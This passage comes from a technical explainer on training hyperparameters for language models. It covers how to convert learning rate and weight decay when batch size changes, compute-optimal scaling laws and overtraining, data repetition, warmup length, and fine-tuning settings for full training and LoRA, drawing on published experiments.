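where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The term with $B$ is large when there are too few steps to get far, and the term with $c_2$ is the penalty for long steps. The sum is smallest when $\eta$ is proportional to $\sqrt{B/D}$, which is the square-root rule.

Once the language model's batch size reached one million tokens, both theoretical rules did worse than leaving every setting unchanged. The best rule overall kept the learning rates fixed and multiplied the matrices' weight decay by $k$. The table shows its losses and those of three rules that differ from it in one setting. The loss at the original batch size was 3.265.

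| Learning rate, matrices | Weight decay, matrices | 256,000 | 512,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Linear | 3.270 | 3.282 | 3.312 | 3.380 |
| Fixed | Fixed | 3.270 | 3.289 | 3.328 | 3.403 |
| Square root | Linear | 3.271 | 3.296 | 3.350 | 3.464 |
| Linear | Linear | 3.283 | 3.340 | 3.449 | 3.665 |
| Best of all 216 rules | | 3.266 | 3.280 | 3.312 | 3.380 |

At batch sizes of 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, the best rules scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. But they beat the fixed-rate rule by only 0.004 and 0.002, and most of these runs used a single seed, so the difference could be noise. At two million tokens, the gaps are much too large to be noise. Even the best rule did 0.114 worse than the original batch size, because 813 steps are too few to match the 13,000 they replaced.

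On images, the best rule multiplied both learning rates by $\sqrt{k}$ and kept both weight decays fixed. It stayed within 0.006 of full retuning, while the rule that worked best on the language model did no better than leaving the settings unchanged. Which rule is best is less certain here, because changing only the random seed shifted results by up to 0.0064. Dang and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differ because the image model was much closer to the best performance it could reach.

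The square-root rule from theory did better than the linear rule in both experiments. Its versions had an average rank of 52 out of 216 on the language model and 60 out of 648 on images, while the linear rule's versions averaged 142 and 348. Momentum partly explains the linear rule's worse results. Changing the best language-model rule to convert Muon's momentum along with the batch size raised the loss at two million tokens from 3.380 to 3.582.

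All this comes from one small language model and one image model, with one starting point for each. Similar experiments have given mixed results. Dang and colleagues cite Islamov and colleagues (2026), who found that the same learning rate was best for batches of 512 to 4,096 sequences with Scion, an optimizer related to Muon. They also cite a blog post by Cesista and Wen (2025), in which the best learning rate for AdamW and Muon grew roughly with the square root of the batch size.

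### The learning rate times the weight decay

A higher learning rate may be better than it looks in the table of losses. The product of the learning rate and the weight decay sets how much each step shrinks the weights. If weight decay scales linearly with the batch size and the learning rate scales with its square root, a 16-fold larger batch makes this product 64 times larger. The product grew only in proportion to the batch size under the rule that did best at 512,000 tokens, which used square roots for both, and under the rule that did best at one and two million.

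Most published rules agree on this product, although they disagree on the learning rate. Here is what they prescribe for a batch four times as large:

| Rule | Optimizer | Learning rate | Weight decay | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | SGD with momentum | × 4 | × 1 | × 4 |
| Krizhevsky's theory | SGD | × 2 | × 2 | × 4 |
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues | AdamW | × 2 | × 2 | × 4 |
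| Bergsma and colleagues | AdamW | × 1 | × 4 | × 4 |
| Dang and colleagues, language | Muon and AdamW | × 1 | × 4 | × 4 |
| Dang and colleagues, images | Muon and AdamW | × 2 | × 1 | × 2 |

Krizhevsky derived the product of the learning rate $\eta$ and the weight decay $\lambda$ by requiring the weights to shrink by the same total amount over the same data. Bergsma and colleagues describe AdamW's weights as a moving average of past updates over roughly the last $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, and keep the number of tokens in that span constant. In the language model from Dang and colleagues, the span at the peak learning rate was about 2,260 steps of 128,000 tokens, or about 300 million tokens. With batches of two million tokens, the best-performing rule kept the span at about 300 million tokens by shortening it to 141 steps. With the old weight decay, the span would have been nearly three times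 as long as the whole run.

The rule with a fixed learning rate may also be closer to the square-root rule than it looks. Yang and colleagues found that, once weight growth and decay balance, each step turns the weights by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. If the same holds for Muon, keeping $\eta$ fixed and multiplying $\lambda$ by $k$ makes each step turn the weights $\sqrt{k}$ times as far. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it does not cover the embeddings and other parts, for which an unchanged learning rate also worked best at the two largest batch sizes.

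### Why one exponent does not suit every direction

Dang and colleagues explain the failure of single rules with the noisy quadratic model, a simplified picture of training in which each direction $i$ has its own curvature $h_i$ and gradient noise $c_i$:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\theta_i^2, \qquad g_i = h_i\theta_i + \sqrt{\frac{c_i}{B}}\,z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is random noise with variance 1. The curvature-to-noise ratio of a direction is $h_i^2/c_i$, which is high where the loss curves sharply and the gradient has little noise.

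Take an optimizer that moves by $\eta$ according to the sign of the gradient, which is roughly what Muon does in this model. Its average movement per step is $\eta$ times the average sign, and the average sign is

$$\operatorname{erf}\!\left(h_i\theta_i\sqrt{\frac{B}{2c_i}}\right)$$

The error function erf is nearly proportional to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. In a noisy direction the input is small, so quadrupling the batch doubles the average movement per step. Training on the same data then takes a quarter as many steps, so the learning rate must double to cover the same distance, which matches the square-root rule. In a clear direction the sign is already right nearly every time, so a larger batch adds almost nothing to each step. The learning rate must then quadruple to cover the same distance, which matches the linear rule.

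Simulations with a single direction also support this. When Dang and colleagues retuned Adam at each batch size, the best learning rate grew roughly as $B^{0.47}$ for a ratio of 0.01, $B^{0.71}$ for a ratio of 1 and $B^{0.94}$ for a ratio of 100. For plain SGD, the exponent stayed between 0.96 and 0.99 at all these ratios. These results fit the older arguments that SGD needs the linear rule and Adam needs the square-root rule when noise dominates. A real network has directions with low and high ratios but usually uses one learning rate for all the weights in a matrix, so any single exponent is wrong for some directions.

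These exponents are all close to a half or higher, so they can't explain why a fixed learning rate worked best on the language model. The theoretical model also leaves out weight decay, which the best-performing rule changed.

Dang and colleagues looked for the effect in a real network by continuing training from checkpoints of the language-model run at 128,000 tokens per batch. Each continuation lasted 134 million tokens, about 8% of the full run. In one version, they switched to two million tokens per batch and multiplied the learning rate by $\sqrt{16}=4$, which gave a higher loss than continuing with small batches. In another, they made the same changes but kept small-batch updates in the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions.

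Keeping those few directions at the small batch size removed 35 to 59.5% of the extra loss for checkpoints from steps 1,000 to 9,000. Keeping 768 random directions at that batch size instead changed the extra loss by at most 3%, while keeping only the steepest 16 removed up to 27%. The effect disappeared for checkpoints from steps 11,000 and 12,000, late in the learning-rate decay.

The contrast with random directions is convincing evidence that most of the damage from a larger batch can come from a tiny fraction of the directions in which the weights can move. It's weaker evidence for the explanation by curvature and noise, because Dang and colleagues chose the directions by steepness and didn't measure the noise in each one. They also returned to small-batch updates in those directions and didn't try a linearly converted rate. The square-root rate may have been too low in the steep directions,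 as the noisy quadratic model implies, or so high that single steps overshot. They measured the loss soon after the switch, not at the end of training.

### How batch size can change the best optimizer

The noisy quadratic model also suggests why Soap led at batch sizes up to one million tokens and Shampoo led at two million, even though Dang and colleagues had retuned both. They prove a simpler case, comparing SGD with Newton's method, which divides each step by the curvature. SGD moves slowly in flat directions. Newton's method moves at the same relative speed in every direction, but dividing by a small curvature magnifies the noise in flat ones. SGD can therefore do better with a small batch, when there is a lot of noise and there are many steps. Newton's method can do better with a very large batch, which leaves little noise and few steps. This reversal remains even when each method uses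 its best learning rate and momentum.

In the language-model experiments the margins were small. Soap's lead was at most 0.012, and Muon went from 0.0035 ahead of Shampoo at a batch size of 512,000 tokens to 0.0037 behind at two million. Soap and Shampoo also swapped places in a second set of runs, which held the length of the weights constant instead of using weight decay. But in the paper that introduced Soap, its advantage over Shampoo grew between 256,000 and two million tokens. Dang and colleagues used a newer variant of Soap and a different model, so whether the lead changes, and at what batch size, probably depends on both.

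### When a conversion is a sensible first guess

For image classifiers with batch normalization, trained by SGD with momentum, the linear rule with gradual warmup is a good choice up to a few thousand images per batch. Goyal and colleagues recommend staying well below the batch size at which the rule fails, because their results were already more sensitive to the learning rate at 8,192 images per batch than at 256.

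For Adam and similar optimizers, a conversion rule is most useful for choosing which learning rates to try. The square-root rule is halfway between a fixed rate and the linear rule on a logarithmic scale. If the batch grows fourfold, runs at the original learning rate, twice that rate and four times that rate test the fixed, square-root and linear rules. If the batch grows 16-fold, going from the fixed rate to the linear rule by doubling the rate each time takes five runs. The weight decay should change so that its product with the learning rate grows with the batch, at least for language models. Dang and colleagues recommend keeping $\beta_1$ and Muon's momentum fixed, which worked best in both of their experiments.

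If a team can't search for a good learning rate, the size of the change in batch size matters most. In the language-model experiment, doubling the batch without changing the learning rate worsened the result by only about 0.004. With a batch 16 times as large, choosing the wrong rule for the learning rate could worsen it by 20 times that amount or more.

Using a conversion rule to set the learning rate is a poor choice in an experiment about batch size itself. Merrill and colleagues, for example, multiplied the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$ when they multiplied the batch size by $k$ to measure the critical batch size. If another rate would have suited the larger batches better, their estimates are too low.

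*Truncate or Not?* is a good example of testing a borrowed rule. It took its formula for Muon's learning rate, and for how some of the AdamW rates depend on batch size, from another group's recipe, then checked the formula with sweeps at its smallest and largest model sizes (60 million and one billion parameters), using two or three token budgets at each size.

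## How long to train

The rules for batch size and learning rate assume that the run length is already set. The rule for run length has changed three times. Hugging Face describes the oldest rule as picking the largest model that fitted the hardware and training it until it began to overfit or the data ran out. A model is overfitting when its validation loss, measured on text held out from training, stops falling and starts to rise.

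That rule suits a team that is short of data. On a very large dataset, validation loss can keep falling slowly for a long time, and the compute might be better used to train a bigger model.

### Stopping early with a large model

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, calculated when to stop. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on web text and fitted the loss with

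$$L(N,S) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters without the embeddings, $S$ the number of steps (adjusted for batch size), and $N_c$ and $S_c$ are constants. The first term is the loss that the model would reach with unlimited training, and the second is the part that more steps would remove. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when the second term is about 0.077/0.76, or 10%, of the first.

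Kaplan and colleagues guessed that researchers usually trained a model until its loss was within about 2% of the value it would eventually reach. By their formula, a model 2.7 times as large, stopped when its loss is still 10% above its own eventual value, reaches the same loss in 7.7 times fewer steps and with 65% less compute.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of training data as compute to the power 0.27. By this rule, a team with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Developers then trained several larger models on about the same amount of text.

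### Twenty tokens per parameter

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded instead that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion.

They estimated the best split in three ways. In the first, they trained each model size for four run lengths and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. In the third, they fitted a formula to the final losses:

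$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third the penalty for finite training. Training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter per token, so the compute is $C = 6ND$. Substituting $D = C/(6N)$ and setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives

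$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

and therefore

$$N = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, $N$ and $D$ both grow with the square root of compute, and the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the number of tokens per parameter rises with compute.

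Hoffmann and colleagues fitted $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, their best-known formula doesn't give a constant 20 tokens per parameter. That number comes from their other two methods.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) partly reconstructed the data and refitted the formula. Schaipp reports their values as $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. The table shows each method's estimate of the best number of tokens per parameter.

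| Method | 1 billion parameters | 67 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, varied run length | 20 | 22 | 21 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed compute | 20 | 25 | 27 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, formula | 27 | 61 | 94 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, formula refitted | 23 | 18 | 16 |

The refit brings the formula back into line with the other two methods. Besiroglu and colleagues also challenged the published confidence intervals. For the exponent of model size, Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 from the formula and 0.462 to 0.534 from the runs with fixed compute. The range from the formula was too narrow to cover the error that the refit exposed.

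Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher scored 60.0%. For the same compute, the refitted formula gives 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to the values used for Chinchilla.

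Chinchilla differed from Gopher in its optimizer as well as its run length. It used AdamW instead of Adam, and its optimizer kept a more precise copy of the weights. On a model with 680 million parameters, these two changes alone clearly lowered the loss. They probably account for some of Chinchilla's lead, though the paper doesn't measure how much.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one cosine schedule, about 131 billion tokens long, for nearly every run, and used the loss at earlier points to represent shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the loss was higher than a short run would have reached with a schedule matched to its length. This made training on less data look worse than it was.

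A learning rate schedule that doesn't match the length of the run makes the loss worse. Hoffmann and colleagues tried cosine schedules from one to five times as long as the run, and the loss was clearly worse once the schedule was more than 25% too long. Their schedules lowered the rate to a tenth of its peak. With a schedule 25% too long, the run ends at about 19% of the peak, which is only about a fivefold decay. In a separate comparison, they found that a fivefold decay was clearly worse than a tenfold one.

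But a higher loss doesn't have to change which model size is best. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this with more than 900 runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the older result, then corrected one thing at a time and measured the exponent with which the best model size grows. These are the values for RefinedWeb, one of their two datasets:

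| Setup | Exponent of model size |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.706 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.602 |
| Cosine decay matched to each run | 0.571 |
| Constant rate, with batch size, learning rate and $\beta_2$ tuned | 0.497 |

The first correction is to count the compute used by the last layer, which turns the model's output into token probabilities. Kaplan and colleagues had left it out. In the models that Porian and colleagues trained, this omission understates the compute by about 10% for the largest model and 90% for the smallest.

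The second correction is to the length of the warmup, an untested setting. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, in every run. Some small models should have finished training by then, but they had to train for longer than was efficient to get past the warmup. The best amount of data therefore seemed large at small scale and seemed to grow slowly as scale increased. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

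Matching the cosine decay to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03. Tuning the optimizer had a larger effect, lowering the exponent from 0.602 to 0.497 without any learning-rate decay. Porian and colleagues did this tuning because, with a fixed batch of half a million tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. They fitted laws for the best batch size and learning rate at each model size, and had to raise $\beta_2$ above 0.95 for small batches.

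So about two-thirds of the gap between 0.835 and 0.497 came from warmup and optimizer settings that the original study had applied unchanged to models of very different sizes, though the exact shares depend on the order of the corrections. The final setup agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues without any learning-rate decay, which is strong evidence that the learning-rate schedule was not the main cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still attributes the disagreement to losses measured too early in training.

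Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they might have neglected to tune a setting that affected the scaling, and that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs.

The study behind the 20-token rule has a similar gap. Hoffmann and colleagues chose their batch sizes using "well-tested heuristics", and Schaipp points out that they didn't study how batch size affected the result. Their peak learning rates ranged only from 0.0002 for the smallest models to 0.000125 for the largest. The rate for the smallest models was well below the GPT-3-style rates for that size.

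This does not seem to have distorted the rule much, since Porian and colleagues tuned these settings and still found 14 to 16 tokens per parameter on RefinedWeb and 11 to 22 on the other dataset. Their evidence is limited because their largest compute budget was about 1/23,000 of Chinchilla's. They also tuned the settings for runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour that ratio, although a further check suggested the effect was small.

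### Why models now train for much longer

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. It leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is lower for a smaller model. Most teams now choose a small model and train it far past that ratio, which is called overtraining. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

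Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens. That is about 3,700 tokens per parameter, more than 180 times the ratio in the rule. Hugging Face first chose a size that would run well on local devices, then set the run length by the compute it had, which was 384 GPUs for about a month.

The refitted formula gives a rough idea of what this choice cost. It puts the loss of such a model at about 2.10. Other combinations of size and data would reach the same loss:

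| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 280 billion | 20 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 690 billion | 98 | 1.25 |
| 4 billion | 2.8 trillion | 690 | 2.9 |
| 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 | 8.6 |

Halving a model from 14 to 7 billion parameters takes only 25% more training compute to reach the same loss. Shrinking it from 4 to 3 billion triples the compute, because that loss is close to the lowest a 3-billion-parameter model can reach.

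Running a model takes about two floating-point operations per parameter per token. The 7-billion-parameter model would therefore make up for its extra training after processing about 400 billion tokens. The 3-billion-parameter model would have to process about 8 trillion tokens before its total compute, including training, fell to that of the 14-billion one, and about 66 trillion to match the 4-billion one. A popular model may well process that much text. For SmolLM3, though, the limited memory of local devices probably justifies the long training better than savings in total compute do.

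These numbers are rough estimates, because the formula is based on runs of at most 500 billion tokens and SmolLM3 was trained on different data. A small error in $\beta$ or $E$ would also change the last row a great deal.

### Longer training and fine-tuning

Longer training may also make a model harder to adapt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from OLMo-1B's three-trillion-token run and trained each one further to follow instructions. They tuned the learning rate of this second stage for each checkpoint and averaged the results of three runs.

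The base model kept improving throughout its training run. After fine-tuning, however, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, it did about as well as the version trained on 1.5 trillion.

The checkpoints all came from one run, so they also differed in how far the learning rate had decayed. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, decaying the learning rate to zero in each run. Their main results are for a model with 30 million parameters, so the longest run used about 4,300 tokens per parameter.

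In a further test, adding random noise of a fixed size to a model's finished weights raised its loss more the longer the model had trained. Past some point, the extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern, and the turning point came earlier at higher rates. A lower rate reduces the damage but also limits how much the model learns from the new data.

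The controlled runs make the effect credible, at least for small models. It did not appear in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. These models had trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, so they may have avoided the effect because of their size or because they had not trained for long enough. SmolLM3 trained on more tokens per parameter than OLMo-1B, but its size is between that of OLMo-1B and the 7-billion-parameter models, so these experiments can't predict how it would behave.

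### How often to repeat the data

Long runs can also use up the good data. The usual rule, from work by Muennighoff and colleagues, is that repeated text remains nearly as useful as fresh text for about four passes. Hugging Face cites them when warning that heavy repetition can be harmful.

Teams already work close to this limit for their scarcest data. Hugging Face had 54 billion tokens of mathematical text for the first stage of SmolLM3's training, which it planned to run for 8 to 9 trillion tokens. Giving mathematics 3% of that stage meant 4.4 to 5 passes, and Hugging Face went no higher. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 3.4 passes of Wikipedia but less than one pass of most other sources. They otherwise kept to a single pass and left repetition to future work, so their results don't show whether their ratio holds for a team that has to repeat most of its data.

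In their standard run, Kaplan and colleagues trained on 131 billion tokens, nearly six passes over their dataset of 22.9 billion. They saw no overfitting, except possibly in the very largest models. This shows that six passes need not make the validation loss rise, but it doesn't show that the last few passes were as useful as new text.

The limit probably depends on regularization, which Kaplan and colleagues didn't vary. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the best weight decay for heavily repeated data was about 30 times the usual value. A rule measured at the usual weight decay may therefore be too strict for a team that retunes weight decay. A good test would compare training on fresh and repeated text over the same number of tokens, with weight decay tuned for each.

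### Cosine or warmup-stable-decay

A team using a cosine schedule has to choose the run length in advance, while warmup-stable-decay lets it extend the run later. Testing several run lengths also takes less compute with warmup-stable-decay. Measuring the final loss after 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens takes three separate cosine runs, or 175 billion tokens. A single run at a constant learning rate, with a separate decay over the last 10% of each length, takes 107.5 billion.

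There is fairly good evidence that the two schedules perform equally well. They tied in Hugging Face's comparison, and Hugging Face cites two earlier studies with the same result, one by DeepSeek on a schedule that lowers the learning rate in steps and one by Hägele and colleagues (2024). Hugging Face doesn't mention searching for the best peak learning rate separately for each schedule, so its comparison could have missed a small advantage for either.

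Kaplan and colleagues had already concluded that the shape of the learning-rate schedule hardly matters, provided that the summed learning rate over the run is large enough and the rate falls almost to zero at the end. Their test was coarse, since it used a model with three million parameters and repeated runs differed by about 0.05 in loss.

Porian and colleagues found the right model size using a constant learning rate with no decay, but cosine decay lowered the loss substantially, including at their larger scales. A constant rate is therefore good enough for comparing model sizes but not for training the final model.

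### Whether 2,000 warmup steps are enough

A fixed warmup of 2,000 steps can be much too long for a small model. Under the rule that Porian and colleagues used, a model with 100 million parameters and half a million tokens per batch would warm up for only 200 steps. For SmolLM3 the same rule gives about 1,300 steps, not far from the 2,000 that Hugging Face used.

The opposite question arises for long runs. In September 2026, Topollai and Choromanska published the most detailed study of it, *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*. They trained models with 60, 100 and 350 million parameters for 128,000 steps, using up to 12 peak learning rates per model size and warmups of zero to 64,000 steps. They kept the learning rate constant after warmup, so each run gave results for many run lengths.

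A short warmup was enough at low peak learning rates, however long the run, but at high peak rates the best warmup length grew with run length, in some cases almost in proportion. The best run for each model size used a peak rate of 0.004 or 0.005 and a warmup of 23 to 39% of all steps. The longer warmup did more than prevent divergence, since some runs with a short warmup trained stably and led at first but later fell behind.

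Topollai and Choromanska explain this with a quadratic loss. In a direction with curvature $h$, a step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the loss by $(1-\eta h)^2$. In a steep direction with $\eta h = 1.99$ at the peak rate, each step removes only 2% of the loss, because the weights jump across the minimum to almost the same height on the other side. Halfway through warmup, $\eta h$ is about 1, and a single step removes nearly all of the loss. In a flat direction with $\eta h = 0.02$ at the peak rate, a step removes 4% at that rate and 2% at half of it, so warmup only slows training. The higher the peak rate, the more directions benefit from a long warmup.

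They then fitted a formula for the loss to three short runs and used it to choose the warmup for longer ones. For the model with 100 million parameters, these are the losses after a million steps, with the formula fitted to the first 75,000:

| Peak learning rate | 1,000 warmup steps | 10% of the run | Warmup from the formula | Loss with that warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.311 | 3.339 | 1,200 steps | 3.312 |
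| 0.002 | 3.402 | 3.340 | 160,000 steps | 3.336 |
| 0.005 | 3.322 | 3.314 | 393,000 steps | 3.303 |

The formula worked well at more than 13 times the length of the runs it was based on. Neither common rule worked well at every learning rate. A fixed 1,000 steps was too short at a learning rate of 0.002, and 10% of the run was too long at 0.0005.

But a team can also choose the peak rate. The lowest rate with 1,000 warmup steps reached 3.311, and the highest rate with 393,000 warmup steps reached 3.303. That difference is about as large as the seed noise in some models of this kind, so the old rule did little harm here as long as the peak rate was low. Large language models usually train at peak rates of 0.0002 to 0.0004, which may be why Hugging Face saw no benefit from longer warmups.

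The study didn't test 2,000 steps as a rule of thumb, it used no weight decay, and its largest model had 350 million parameters. Larger models needed a longer warmup just to train successfully, so 2,000 steps may not be enough for much bigger ones at high learning rates. In sweeps where every run has the same short warmup, high learning rates look worse than they are, especially in long runs. This could explain part of the finding that the best learning rate falls as runs get longer.

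## Whether the rules hold when a trained model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, usually to make it follow instructions or do one job well. Most of the evidence so far comes from models trained from scratch, and fine-tuning differs in ways that could change the best settings. The weights already hold useful knowledge, which a high learning rate can damage without making training diverge. The dataset may have only a few hundred examples, so people often train on it several times, and a run may last only a few hundred steps. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write that choices such as learning rate, batch size and number of passes are "typically rediscovered from scratch for every new model and dataset".

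### Training small added matrices

Many people don't train all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ is $m \times n$, then $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$, where the rank $r$ is small. The scale $\alpha$ is fixed. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, but at rank 16 its $A$ and $B$ have 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. Adam needs running averages only for those weights. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from Thinking Machines Lab, a company that offers fine-tuning tools, calculates that LoRA takes slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning, because it skips the gradient for $W$.

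$B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. While $B$ is tiny, changes to $A$ have almost no effect, so the effective learning rate rises during training even if the nominal one is constant.

### The usual settings

Four rules of thumb are common:

- use small batches, of about 128 examples
- use a low learning rate, about 0.00002 when training all the weights
- go through the data two to four times
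- with LoRA, use about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning

The first three rules match the settings of TULU, an instruction-tuning project from the Allen Institute for AI. TULU used batches of 128 examples, a peak learning rate of 0.00002 with linear decay, and three passes over the data. Pareja, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*, say many people regard TULU as a gold standard. The LoRA rule comes from Thinking Machines Lab's own experiments. The lab's product documentation repeats the rule in its *lora primer* and warns that people often keep their old learning rate by mistake when they switch to LoRA. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide in the documentation for its TRL training library, has instructions for reproducing the results.

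### Large batches against the TULU settings

Pareja and colleagues tested the TULU settings on models with three to seven billion parameters, training all the weights. In their main experiments, they trained IBM's Granite 7B on about 825,000 examples of instructions, knowledge and skills. They compared three batch sizes at a learning rate of 0.00002. The table shows each batch size's best scores on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The passes and steps are for the best MMLU score and were calculated from the number of examples processed.

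| Batch size (examples) | MMLU | MT-Bench | Passes | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 51.6% | 6.41 | 2.5 | 16,400 |
| 3,840 | 52.6% | 6.77 | 4.5 | 960 |
| 7,680 | 52.9% | 6.83 | 10.8 | 1,160 |

Pareja and colleagues write that every run took about the same number of steps, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. A run of 16,400 steps with batches of 3,840 would make 76 passes over the data, but their settings call for 10. The small-batch run therefore made far more updates than the others before reaching its best score, and it still plateaued lower.

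Gradient noise may be one reason the larger batch did better. The learning rate stayed constant after warmup, and a rate that suits a batch of 3,840 may be too high for one of 128. The square-root rule would lower it to about 0.0000037, which Pareja and colleagues didn't try on Granite. They did try 0.000001 with both batch sizes on Mistral 7B. The larger batch still did better on MT-Bench, but the two were equal on a set of other benchmarks. The larger batch's advantage may therefore be real, but the evidence is limited to one seed per setting and a difference of about one percentage point on MMLU.

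The larger batches also needed more data before they outperformed smaller ones. On MMLU, models trained with batches of 3,840 scored higher than those trained with batches of 7,680 until about 3.75 million examples had been processed. On MT-Bench, they stayed ahead until about 8.5 million.

Two studies of LoRA that retuned the learning rate for each batch size fit this pattern. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on 100,000 mathematics examples. The best accuracy was about 20% with batches of 16, 64 and 128, and began to fall at 256. Thinking Machines Lab used 10,000 reasoning examples and got the lowest loss with small batches, both for LoRA and for full fine-tuning. Larger batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help.

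The small-batch rule therefore holds for a fixed amount of data, as it does in pretraining. A team that can make five or ten passes over the data has some reason to try batches of several thousand when it trains all the weights of a model with three to seven billion parameters.

The best batch size may also depend on the task. In *SmolTulu*, Alrashed (2024) varied the learning rate and batch size on a 135-million-parameter model. A high ratio of learning rate to batch size gave better scores on school mathematics and science questions, while a low ratio was better for following instructions and completing everyday descriptions. A team that tunes on one benchmark may therefore choose settings that are worse on another.

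### How low the learning rate should be

Pareja and colleagues support a low learning rate for full fine-tuning. On Granite 7B, raising the rate from 0.00002 to 0.0001 left MMLU at 52% but lowered MT-Bench from 6.76 to 6.47. They think small steps keep the model close to its pretrained weights, so it forgets less.

But 0.00002 was the lowest rate in that sweep, so the best rate may be lower. For Mistral 7B, the lowest of the three rates tested also worked best, at 0.000001, a twentieth of the TULU value. The evidence for using a low rate is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular value. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes a model easier to damage, which is one reason two models of the same size might need different rates.

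Warmup and decay mattered little in these runs. Granite did about as well with no warmup as with 25 or 100 steps. Cosine decay gave almost the same MMLU score as a constant learning rate and a slightly lower MT-Bench score. But it reached its best results after less than half as many examples, which is a good reason to keep it when compute is limited.

### Ten times the rate for LoRA

Thinking Machines Lab tested LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models, with a separate learning-rate sweep for each condition. The best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A formula fitted to sweeps on 14 models put the ratio at 9.8, with no sign that it changed with model width. For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, preliminary evidence suggested a ratio nearer 15, which makes sense if LoRA's matrix $B$ needs time to grow.

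When the learning rate was tuned, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, as long as it was applied to all the layers and had enough capacity for the data. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the model learns from whether its answers are correct, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

Nobody has explained the factor of ten. Thinking Machines Lab tried to derive it and instead got the model's width divided by $2\alpha$, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and the $\alpha$ of 32 used in the experiments.

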